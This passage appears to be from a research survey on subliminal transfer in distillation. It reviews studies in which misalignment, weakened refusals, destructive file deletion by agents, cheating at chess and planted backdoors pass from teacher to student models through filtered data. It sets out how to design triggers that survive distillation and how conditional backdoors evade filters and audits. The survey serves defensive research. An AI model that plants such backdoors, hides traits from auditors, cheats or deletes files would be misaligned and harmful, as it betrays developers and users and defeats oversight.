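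A developer can more easily choose a judge from another model family. No experiment with such a judge showed transmission that met the researchers' criterion, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger judges, some from the student's own family. These judges still preferred some lists to others, but they preferred different ones, which did not move the student towards the animal. Across all the experiments, the effect was clearly weaker with judges from another family, though effects this small may have gone undetected in individual experiments.

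The effect extends beyond animal preferences. In 12 further experiments, with 40 pairs of students each, the judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Seven of the experiments showed transmission at some point in training. Six showed it at the end, but in two of those the students had moved away from the judge's preference.

Many developers also use rewards that a program calculates, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Kim and Choi used only scores from judge models, and program-checked rewards appear to be untested in planted-trait experiments. Comparing an answer with the correct number can't pass on a preference for an animal. A biased model could still influence the training if it chose the problems or wrote the tests, because the choice of examples alone can create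 a trait. An experimenter could measure this by having an owl-loving model and a clean model each write tests for the same coding problems, training separate students on each set of rewards, and comparing how often the students name owls.

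## Does planted misalignment reach the student?

Planted misalignment reaches students, but less reliably than a planted preference for an animal. Depending on the model and the carrier data, a misaligned teacher's student may give harmful answers to more than half of the test questions or to almost none. Few defences have results for this trait.

### Making and judging a misaligned teacher

Most experimenters make the teacher through emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such a model may endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial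 advice has the same effect.

For their own teachers, Askin and colleagues wrote 12 training sets, each combining a topic (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). A teacher trained on the harmful answers from one set also becomes misaligned on the others, to varying degrees. A system prompt or a steering vector can also make a teacher misaligned without fine-tuning.

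Keywords can't reliably identify harmful answers, so a judge model has to read every answer. It usually gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment (whether the answer is safe, truthful and helpful) and one for coherence (whether it is fluent and relevant). Askin and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which is unhelpful but shows only that training has damaged the model.

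### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, then had it write number sequences and, separately, step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences. They also removed every mathematics solution with a wrong answer and any misaligned reasoning, so the student could not have just copied careless or hostile work. Students of this teacher gave misaligned answers to open questions on unrelated subjects, while control students trained on solutions from aligned teachers did not.

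### Successes and failures with number sequences

Later attempts with number sequences have had very mixed results. Liu and colleagues, whose defence against drift in a known direction appears above, gave Qwen2.5-7B a malicious system prompt and trained three students on the numbers it generated. They asked each student eight open questions, 20 times each. The base model gave no misaligned answers, while an average of 29.55% of the students' answers were misaligned (standard deviation 2.44 points).

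The same procedure with Llama-3.1-8B produced 0.63% misaligned answers. With 160 answers per student, that is an average of one per student, and the published standard deviation is consistent with three students giving zero, one and two misaligned answers. The defended Llama students also averaged 0.63%, so this result is no evidence that the defence works.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment, in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but could not do so reliably. They therefore tested liminal training, their fading penalty on early drift, only on animal preferences and on answering in French. Model size alone does not explain the failure, since Qwen2.5-7B was among their models too. Training length might explain it, since they made three passes through 7,500 sequences in their animal experiments with numbers, whereas Liu and colleagues made ten passes through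 up to 10,000.

In this setting, almost no misalignment reached students from a different model family than their teacher. Liu and colleagues used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as both teachers and students, and trained each student on the 10,000 sequences, out of 40,000, that the student rated most typical of the malicious prompt. Qwen students of a Qwen teacher gave 45.2% misaligned answers, and Gemma students of a Gemma teacher gave 8.2%. The rate was below 1% in all six pairs from different families.

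Students can also learn harmful actions from number sequences. In *Beyond Owls*, a Qwen3.6-27B teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the game, and won 90.6% of its games. Three students trained on its number sequences by logit distillation, matching its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. They tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their 64 games each. Cheating is easier to score than malice because no model can win in this environment without it.

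### Ordinary text and worked mathematics

Llama-3.1-8B acquired almost nothing from malicious number sequences, but other data can make it badly misaligned. Askin and colleagues made four misaligned teachers from it and trained students by sequence distillation, logit distillation and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token. The table shows the average percentage of misaligned answers.

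| Training method | Ordinary text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The teachers averaged 83.3% and the base model 6.7%. Under sequence distillation, students trained on ordinary text acquired about two thirds of that gap, and students trained on mathematics acquired a quarter, although the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples.

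Some of the difference may come from harmful content that the filter missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both filtered the ordinary text and judged the students, so any kind of bad advice that it tends to overlook could have stayed in the data. The mathematics data is less likely to contain such content. In one variation, the students used logit distillation on the reference solutions that come with the problems, so the teacher supplied only probabilities and none of the text. Their misalignment rate was still 21.8%.

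These figures lack a control student trained on the same mathematics by an aligned teacher. Indirect evidence suggests that the training itself did not cause the misalignment. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train models that were already misaligned, the misalignment rate fell almost to the base model's with each of the three methods.

Paraphrases can also carry misalignment. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was both teacher and student, and the misaligned teacher reworded ordinary answers to Alpaca instructions. A filter kept only the versions that a judge scored at 78 or more for alignment. After training on 10,000 of them, the student gave misaligned answers 5.5% of the time, up from 0.32%. When asked how to make a quick buck, it suggested stealing from family members to invest in penny stocks and cryptocurrencies. Both rates come from only nine open-ended questions, and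 the test had no comparison student trained on a clean model's paraphrases, so it is unclear how much of the rise is drift.

### Unsafe advice in the laboratory

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in an experiment designed and run by an AI system. The teacher trained on unsafe laboratory procedures and wrong answers to safety questions, then answered thousands of requests for laboratory advice. GPT-4o discarded every answer it classified as unsafe. Students trained on 2,380 of the remaining answers, all text, and then took a test of 133 multiple-choice questions with pictures.

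Over three runs, these students chose an unsafe option in 48.6% of cases, compared with 20.3% for the untuned model and 18.3% for students of a regular teacher. When shown a flammability symbol, for example, one student recommended storing the chemical in a pressurised container. The students' rate was about 30 percentage points higher than in either comparison group, so the filter did not make the data safe to train on.

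It is less clear that the transfer was subliminal, because the training data and the test are both about laboratory safety, and the filter could miss advice that is poor but not obviously unsafe. One answer that passed the filter says to keep used sharps "in containers" until a healthcare provider confirms the collection instructions, but doesn't say that the containers must be puncture-proof.

The test also cannot distinguish a tendency to give unsafe advice from a lack of knowledge. If all three wrong options count as unsafe, a model that guesses at random would score 75% unsafe. The regular teacher was the unmodified base model, so the control does not show what a teacher fine-tuned on harmless but mediocre advice would have passed on. It is also unclear which model the teacher was based on, because the main text gives Qwen3.5-9B as the base of both teacher and student, but the appendix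 names Qwen2.5-7B for the teacher.

### Lost refusals

A teacher can also become unsafe by losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this loss reaches students. They used a steering vector to weaken refusal in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by varying amounts, had these teachers answer harmless prompts, and trained one student on each set of answers. GPT-4.1 then judged the students' responses to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses at four of the five steering strengths.

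| Steering of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers summarise each row with a transfer ratio:

Transfer ratio = (student − clean control) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

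For Qwen at the strongest setting, this ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%. Unlike the residual fraction, it compares the student with its teacher, so it measures how much of the trait reaches the student without any defence.

Llama's students hardly changed until the teacher almost never refused. A teacher that gave unsafe responses to 45% of the requests produced a student that did so for 5%, close to the control's 2%.

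With strong steering, the Llama student's 25% has a 95% interval of 17.5% to 34.3%, well above the control's 0.6% to 7.0%. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, because each setting has only one student. König and colleagues also did not steer any teacher in a random direction, so part of the effect could come from steering the teacher at all, whatever the direction. Some of the trait may also have been visible in the text, because they filtered out only repetitive or failed answers, and a teacher that refuses less may well sound more compliant on harmless prompts too.

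### Agents that delete files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools. They trained a teacher based on Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts, using 150 tasks where deletion was appropriate. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as generating reports. The researchers discarded any plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained students on the rest.

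The test tasks were ambiguous, such as handling a suspicious file, and the agents could choose between destructive tools and reversible ones such as archiving. In the single-turn test an agent only wrote a plan, while in the multi-turn test it could investigate before deciding, and its actions took effect. Dang and colleagues trained a control student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and a format-matched control whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

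| Group | Destructive first action, single turn | Destructive first action, multi-turn | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Students of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task control rose by 15 points in the single-turn test without a destructive teacher. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the short plans in the training data, which teach a student to commit to one action immediately. The rise nearly disappeared when agents could investigate first, but students of the deleting teacher remained 20 points above the format-matched control. Comparing these students only with the base model in the single-turn test would have counted the effect of format as part of the trait.

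The groups did not train on equal amounts of data. In three repetitions, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of the deleting teacher's 400 plans, but at least 397 of the controls'. The filter may also have created a signal by removing some kinds of task more often than others. But the effect also appeared without heavy filtering. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the filter kept most of the data. The 14-billion-parameter students chose destructive actions first in 33.1% of cases, compared with 3.8% for their base model, and the 32-billion-parameter students did so in 22.8%, compared with 6.6% for theirs.

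A more realistic test showed little sign of transfer. The trait was a habit of giving every user full access to a file, and the agents worked on TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks. The student issued a permission command on 26 tasks, and on two of them its first such command gave every user full access. The base model never did this. Dang and colleagues base no claim on this difference because it is small and comes from a single run.

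### Why misalignment is harder to measure than a favourite animal

The most obvious difficulty in measuring misalignment is its low rate. A student that names owls in 40% of its answers stands out after a few dozen questions, but one that gives harmful answers 1% of the time may give none in 100 questions.

Judge errors add to the problem. Suppose that a judge catches a share s of the truly misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is:

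sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

If the judge catches 80% of misaligned answers (s) and wrongly flags 2% of aligned ones (f), a true rate of 1% is measured as 2.8%, and most of that is false alarms. Subtracting the clean controls' rate removes f, but the remaining difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, here 0.78, so it understates residual transmission. The residual fraction is unaffected because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by s − f. This holds only if the judge makes the same errors in every group. Askin and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and a second judge model, while König and colleagues relied on GPT-4.1 alone.

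Incoherent answers can make a harmful defence look useful. Suppose undefended students always answer coherently, and 30% of their answers are misaligned. If a defence damages the students so much that half their answers become nonsense, the misalignment rate falls to about 15%, even though the students are no less inclined to give misaligned answers. Reporting the share of coherent answers and the misalignment rate among them would reveal this.

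Misalignment also has many parts, and the measured rate depends on which ones the questions test. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-14B, the teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring. Its student gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice but only 25.8% of requests to summarise texts about sport. An average of the two rates would hide this difference. Rates are also hard to compare between studies that use different questions. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of Askin and colleagues' questions and close to none on other sets.

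The number of harmless options affects how much of the trait a student appears to have acquired. When Dang and colleagues offered agents only one alternative to the destructive tools, the base model chose destruction 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five alternatives, the figures were 9.2% and 49.9%. The gap between the two models was therefore 5.5 points in the first test and 40.7 in the second, because the base model's high rate in the first test left little room for the student's to be higher.

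### Defences tested on misalignment

The most detailed results come from the Qwen students of Liu and colleagues, who compared their own known-direction penalty with a general KL penalty, which does not require knowing the trait. The residual fractions below are upper limits because there was no clean control.

| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
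| None | 29.55% | 99.9% | |
| Known direction | 6.45% | 99.9% | 22% |
| General, weight 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.2% | 89% |
| General, weight 1 | 20.06% | 96.4% | 68% |
| General, weight 2 | 9.87% | 91.1% | 33% |
| General, weight 5 | 3.57% | 87.6% | 12% |

The general penalty can stop most of the transmission, but doing so lowers accuracy by about 12 points. The penalty in the known direction causes no measurable loss of accuracy. But its 6.45% is an average of three students with a standard deviation of 5.25 points, so the protection varied a lot between students.

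Liu and colleagues also scored each sequence in the malicious teacher's data by how much more likely the malicious prompt made it, then sorted the sequences into six equal groups by score. A student trained on the top group gave 36.4% misaligned answers, and one trained on the bottom group gave none. Filtering by this score might therefore work, but it requires knowing the trait. The experiment also trained only one student per group.

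Filters that look for harmful content have done badly. Askin and colleagues had Gemini discard misaligned answers while students trained by on-policy distillation. The filter removed 15% to 20% of the students' answers, but the students became as misaligned as they did without it. Dang and colleagues added a judge model to their keyword filter, and the average rate of destructive first actions was 41.8% with the judge and 35.5% with the keyword filter alone. The judge removed only one plan from the whole collection. One student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% when it was retrained without that plan, so the increase in the average probably reflects variation between training runs.

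In Askin and colleagues' experiments, training with an aligned teacher restored alignment in models that had learned misalignment directly from harmful examples. This method has not yet been tested on students that acquired misalignment from a teacher's harmless-looking data.

For most other defences, the evidence on subliminal learning comes from tests of preferences. STIFLE, consensus decoding and inoculation prompting were tested on favourite animals, and paraphrasing by an independent model was tested on preferences for a religion, two politicians and a country. Gisler and colleagues also tested only favourite animals when they had biased teachers write the paraphrases. Liminal training would be the easiest of these defences to test on misalignment next, because Liu and colleagues' Qwen students become misaligned consistently enough to serve as a positive control.

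## Do planted backdoors reach the student?

Students trained to match a teacher's full probabilities often acquire its backdoor, while students trained on a few thousand samples of its text almost never do. But sampled text can pass on a backdoor if there are enough samples, or if the data contains faint traces of both the trigger and the behaviour.

### Measuring with and without the trigger

A backdoored student behaves normally until the trigger appears, so one rate can't describe it. The experimenter has to ask the same questions twice, with the trigger and without it. If T is the trait rate with the trigger and N the rate without it, the backdoor's strength is the gap between them, and residual transmission becomes a difference between two gaps:

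Residual transmission = (T − N) for defended students − (T − N) for clean controls

The gap in the clean controls matters because a trigger is often a stray word or number mid-sentence, which can confuse even a model with no backdoor.

The gap can also mislead if reported alone. Suppose a defence lowers the rate of harmful answers with the trigger from 60% to 50%, but raises the rate without it from 5% to 45%. The gap shrinks from 55 points to 5, so the backdoor seems almost gone, but the student is now dangerous in ordinary use. Researchers should therefore publish both rates. A third measurement, with an unrelated word in place of the trigger, shows whether the student responds to this trigger or to anything unusual in the prompt.

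### Why carrier data may hold little sign of a backdoor

A teacher's preference for owls is always present, even when the teacher is writing numbers. A perfectly hidden backdoor, by contrast, would not affect the teacher's answers to prompts without the trigger. The teacher's carrier data would have the same distribution as a clean teacher's, so students could not learn the backdoor from it.

Real backdoors are not perfectly hidden, because fine-tuning a teacher to react to a trigger also slightly shifts its probabilities on other prompts. How much of that shift reaches the student depends on how the student is trained. Suppose the backdoor raises the probability of some token from 10.0% to 10.1%. In logit distillation, the student trains on the 10.1% directly. In sequence distillation, it trains only on the token the teacher happened to write, and it would take about 360,000 draws at that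 position for the shift to reach twice its standard error. Many small shifts in the same direction can add up, as they do for favourite animals, but their total is smaller for a backdoor.

### One backdoor, four ways to train the student

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. One teacher model was Qwen3-1.7B, with students based on the same model and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The other was Gemma 4 E4B, with students based on E4B and the smaller E2B.

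Each student trained on 3,000 examples, which were either number sequences or answers to open questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. For each kind of data, one student trained on text sampled from the teacher, and another trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in the same text. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the students refused test prompts with and without the trigger.

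The researchers tried four triggers. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that students refused, first for the trigger that transferred best overall and then averaged over all four.

| Student | Base model | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
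| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| **Average, best trigger** | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
| **Average, all triggers** | 2.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 31.0 |

With the best trigger, sequence distillation raised triggered refusal by an average of 0.4 points on each dataset, while logit distillation on Dolly raised it by 57 points. The rates are multiples of half a point, which implies 200 test prompts, so the 0.4-point rise amounts to nine refusals instead of six across four students. Averaged over all triggers, students trained on sampled text refused slightly less often than the base models.

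The student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts refused only 4% of the same prompts without the trigger, so its refusals depended on the trigger rather than on a general reluctance to answer. This is less clear for the small Qwen student trained on the teacher's probabilities for numbers. Its refusal rate rose from zero to 6.5% with the trigger and from zero to 3% without it, so ordinary refusal accounted for nearly half of the apparent backdoor.

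The "best" trigger worked best only with Dolly. With number sequences and logit distillation, it was the weakest of the four on average, and Gemma 4 E4B refused 35% of prompts that contained one of the other triggers. Mansurov and colleagues chose two numerical triggers because they expected them to suit number sequences, and on average both did better there than the two verbal ones. A test with a single trigger could therefore rank the training methods correctly and still badly underestimate one of them.

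### What counted as a refusal

The researchers' first scoring method could have hidden the whole effect. It counted only answers that contained, word for word, the one refusal sentence the teachers had learned. Every student scored zero by this measure, including the one that the judge model scored at 85.5%, because the students had learned to refuse in their own words. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled answers. On the teachers, which do repeat the sentence, its rates were within a percentage point of the exact count.

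Some of the refusals were also hard to recognise as a backdoor. In 14 of 60 refusals by the larger Qwen students, the student gave the trigger as the reason. One said that it could not write a database query because the trigger word was not valid in the query language. An auditor would probably take this for sensible error checking, and it may partly be that, because the students may have become more likely to refuse garbled prompts in general. The base models answered the same prompts, but a better control would be to test students of a clean teacher as well, and to include prompts that contain some other misplaced word.

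A more sensitive score suggests that sampled text may have carried something after all. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability of each token in the fixed sentence after a triggered prompt. For Gemma 4 E4B, the average log-probability per token rose from −3.20 in the base model to −1.38 after sequence distillation on Dolly, or from about 4% to 25% (as a geometric mean), although the student hardly ever refused. The researchers report students' scores only for triggered prompts, and they have no clean teacher's student for comparison. The rise could be the beginning of a backdoor, a general lean towards refusing, or just a result of training on 3,000 short answers.

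### Benchmark knowledge in the same experiment

Mansurov and colleagues contrast the backdoor with knowledge of two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC-Challenge (school-level science questions). They fine-tuned separate teachers on questions from each test, then trained students on number sequences or Dolly answers that contained no test material. Sequence distillation raised the students' average GPQA score by 3.2 points with number sequences and 4.8 with Dolly answers. Their average ARC-Challenge score rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points, respectively.

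For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers also used a control teacher that had not trained on either test. This control accounts for much of the GPQA gain from numbers but little of the other gains.

| Test and training data | Gain with clean teacher | Gain with test-trained teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers, text | +2.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| GPQA, numbers, logits | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
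| GPQA, Dolly, text | 0.0 | +5.1 | +5.1 |
| GPQA, Dolly, logits | −0.5 | +3.5 | +4.0 |
| ARC, numbers, text | −2.6 | +6.3 | +8.9 |
| ARC, numbers, logits | +2.0 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| ARC, Dolly, text | −0.8 | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ARC, Dolly, logits | −1.0 | +6.7 | +7.7 |

With GPQA and sampled numbers, the clean teacher produced 57% of the gain. The remaining 1.5 points amount to three questions out of 198, on a test where guessing scores 25% and the untrained student scored 26%. The ARC differences are much larger and are better evidence that sampled text carried something from the teacher. That may not have been knowledge of science, since the teachers had practised answering with a single letter and their students may have become better at handling that format.

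Even so, the ARC result shows that 3,000 sampled examples were enough to transmit some traits in this setup, so the backdoor's failure to reach the student is more informative. The researchers' explanation is that test training changes a teacher's output almost everywhere, while a backdoor leaves it nearly unchanged unless the trigger appears. They trained most students with only one seed, so small differences between cells of either table mean little.

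### Some triggers survive and others do not

Logit distillation doesn't always transmit a backdoor. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors in Llama 2 teachers. Each backdoor was meant to make the teacher answer harmful requests when the trigger appeared. The students, clean copies of Llama 2 Chat 7B, were trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the Alpaca instructions. A judge model then scored the students' answers to 300 harmful requests.

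The teachers gave harmful answers 5 to 81 percentage points more often with the trigger than without it. For the students, the gap was between −2 and 3 points. The strongest backdoor most clearly failed to transfer. It worked in 93.3% of the teacher's triggered answers, but the student gave harmful answers to only 2.0% of requests with the trigger and 1.3% without it. One teacher's gap was only 5 points, so its student's gap of zero is weak evidence about transfer.

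De Muri and colleagues attribute these failures to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers usually pick triggers that users will not type by accident. Such triggers also rarely occur in the training data, so the student learns nothing about how the teacher responds to them. The researchers then designed triggers that have more in common with ordinary text. The teacher still behaves normally on clean data, but its probabilities there lean slightly towards the hidden behaviour. The backdoor transferred more strongly when more of the clean examples had this lean.

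The table shows how often teachers and students showed the planted behaviour without and with such a trigger, after logit distillation on Alpaca.

| Planted behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher, without / with | Student, without / with | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.3% / 98.4% | 45.3% / 63.3% | 18.0 |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2, Llama 2 | 3.1% / 96.3% | 5.1% / 25.3% | 20.2 |
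| Harmful answers | Llama 2, Mistral | 4.0% / 98.1% | 21.1% / 20.7% | −0.4 |
| Answers in French | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.8% / 82.9% | 1.7% / 49.7% | 48.0 |
| Answers in French | Llama 2, Llama 2 | 4.1% / 89.8% | 1.9% / 62.8% | 60.9 |
| Answers in French | Llama 2, Mistral | 4.1% / 89.8% | 3.3% / 68.6% | 65.3 |

The Mistral student that gave harmful answers shows why both rates are necessary. It gave them just as often without the trigger as with it (20.7%), so it had lost some of its safety training and acquired no measurable backdoor. The triggered rate alone would have suggested partial transmission. The Qwen student had lost some of its safety training and also acquired a backdoor. The teacher may not have caused all of the lost safety, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. In the researchers' main experiment, with Llama 3 models, students of a clean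 teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, and about 20% after training on mathematics.

The French backdoor transferred cleanly in all three teacher-student pairs, including from Llama 2 to Mistral. Using a student from a different model family did not stop it, though this usually stops an animal preference from being passed on through number sequences.

An attacker who designs such a trigger has to guess what data the student will train on. De Muri and colleagues report that the backdoor usually reached the student even when the guess was wrong, but one of their comparisons is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Students trained on the expected dataset gave harmful answers to 23.9% of triggered requests. For students trained on two other datasets, the rates were 7.8% and 8.9%, no higher than the rate for a clean teacher's students without any trigger.

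One of the four triggers Mansurov and colleagues tested was of this surviving kind, and it worked best on Dolly. The other three were rarer but still produced an average gap of 19 points there, far more than De Muri and colleagues found for the usual backdoors. The planted behaviour may explain the difference, because every chat model already refuses some requests, whereas answering harmful ones goes against the student's safety training.

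### A conditional preference in ordinary text

*Phantom Transfer*, whose unconditional preferences survived most data defences, also includes a conditional one. Draganov and colleagues tried to make students favour Catholicism only when the user mentioned Ronald Reagan. Half of the 50,000 short instruction-answer pairs were clean. A biased model wrote both the instructions and the answers in the other half, so the instructions could carry faint traces of the trigger and the answers faint traces of the preference. The researchers filtered out visible references to either. The students trained on sampled text.

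The test used the same 50 questions about religion with no context, an unrelated context (robotics or jazz), a related one (the United States), and four phrases that named Reagan. All four students named Catholicism more often in the Reagan contexts than in the unrelated ones or with no context. The United States context also raised the rate, though by less, so the students had learned the trigger somewhat imprecisely.

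The pattern remained after an informed judge model filtered the data, and also after another model paraphrased the answers. In a blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues write that these defences "don't have much of an effect". They give the rates only in a chart, so we can't calculate a residual fraction as precisely as for the unconditional preferences. The chart also has no clean students, which would show whether, and by how much, mentioning an American president changes which religion a model names even without a backdoor.

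The method did not work for every pair. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that Catholicism was supposed to trigger a preference for Reagan, the result was much weaker.

Paraphrasing the answers is also an incomplete defence against this kind of data, because it leaves the traces in the prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts as well would be a stronger test.

### Audits without the trigger

Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished students. In the simplest audit, they asked a student open questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong with the student. The table shows how many of ten audits flagged a problem.

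| Student | Unconditional preference for Reagan | Conditional preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 | 10 | 8 |
| OLMo-2 | 10 | 0 |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 3 | 1 |

The audits raised an alarm every time for the unconditional preference. For the conditional preference, only Gemma-3 stood out from the clean model, and none of its audits identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. In a second kind of audit, the researchers wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the student finish it. These audits raised an alarm in five of ten cases for conditional Gemma-3 and in four for the clean model.

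Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over many turns, did no better. When instructed to look for conditional behaviour, it gave the backdoored Gemma-3 an average score of 5.0 out of 10 for signs of a backdoor, and the clean Gemma-3 4.8. Even a tool that looks for a backdoor is unlikely to find one if it never tries the right trigger.

### Is low transfer through text reassuring?

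The results of Mansurov and colleagues are encouraging for a developer who buys or generates a few thousand ordinary examples. If the teacher is suspect, training on its text is safer than matching its probabilities, and the student may lose little performance. In their experiment, sequence distillation on Dolly passed on as much benchmark performance as logit distillation did.

A backdoor can still reach the student when the dataset is larger. In *Beyond Owls*, Qwen3.5-9B teachers answered in French when the prompt gave a female name, and their students trained only on number sequences. After logit distillation on 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of others, compared with 95.5% and 0.0% for their teachers. A student trained on sampled numbers also acquired the backdoor, but it first answered a female-name prompt in French only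 after about 3.4 million training examples. That is hundreds of times as much training as the students in Mansurov and colleagues' study received, so the near-zero rates in that study may reflect the amount of text as well as the type of training.

Who wrote the data also matters. In most of these experiments, the prompts were benign and only the teacher had a backdoor. The conditional preference in *Phantom Transfer* shows that sampled text alone can pass a backdoor to the student when a supplier also controls the prompts.

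Experimenters could measure the triggered rates in this section only because they knew the triggers. A developer who receives a student with an unknown backdoor can measure only the untriggered rate, which was zero for the French-speaking students. A trigger as common as a female name would soon turn up in ordinary testing, but a rare phrase might not turn up until an attacker used it.

Planted backdoors are therefore most useful for choosing a training method or defence in advance, and the choice of trigger matters a great deal. For the larger Qwen student trained on Dolly with logit distillation, triggered refusal ranged from 10.5% to 69.0% across the four triggers. De Muri and colleagues warn that tests with the usual rare triggers create "a false sense of security". An experimenter should plant several kinds of trigger and judge a defence by the one that transfers most strongly to the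 student, since an attacker would choose that one.

Hardly any defences have been tested against a planted backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* tested filtering and paraphrasing, but De Muri and colleagues leave defences to future work. STIFLE, which looks for a trait that is consistent across datasets, has not been tested on conditional traits.

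## How many datasets, students and prompts does a test need?

Detecting a residual fraction of one tenth takes roughly 17 defended students and 17 clean controls, even if the trait transmits strongly and the students differ little. Most experimenters train one to six students per condition, which is enough to show that a trait transmits strongly but usually too few to show whether a defence lets a little of it through.

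### Statistical power

Two students trained the same way will name owls at slightly different rates, so some gap between defended and undefended students will appear even if the defence does nothing. The convention is to count a gap as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. This typically means the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

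Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the standard error is 10 percentage points, so that only gaps above 19.6 points count as detected. The test will detect a true difference of 10 points about 17% of the time and one of 19.6 points half the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, the true difference has to be 28 points, or (1.96 + 0.84) × 10, because 80% of estimates fall no further than 0.84 standard errors below the true value.

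Low power also makes the effects that a test does find look larger than they are. In this example, if the true difference is 10 points, an estimate passes the test only when chance raises it to 19.6 points or more, so every estimate that passes would be at least about twice the true difference.

### One student is one repetition

Many experimenters ask each student 50 questions, 100 times each. If a student names owls in 40% of these 5,000 answers, the textbook formula gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/5,000), or 0.7 percentage points. This measures only the uncertainty about that one student. A developer wants to know how the defence will affect the next student, and for that purpose the 5,000 answers are a single repetition. Treating them as thousands of repetitions is the most serious statistical error in this kind of test.

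Suppose that a group has d datasets, t students trained on each dataset, p prompts and k answers from each student to each prompt. The variance of the group's average trait rate is then approximately:

Var(average) = σ_D²/d + σ_T²/(d·t) + σ_P²/p + σ_A²/(d·t·p·k)

The four terms come from differences between generated datasets, training runs on the same dataset, prompts, and repeated answers to the same prompt. The next table shows each term in squared percentage points, using invented standard deviations of 9, 4, 30 and 39 points, respectively.

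| Design | Datasets | Training | Prompts | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 1 student, 50 prompts × 100 answers | 81 | 16 | 18 | 0.3 | 10.7 points |
| The same, with 1,000 answers per prompt | 81 | 16 | 18 | 0.03 | 10.7 points |
| 1 dataset, 5 students, 50 × 100 | 81 | 3.2 | 18 | 0.06 | 10.1 points |
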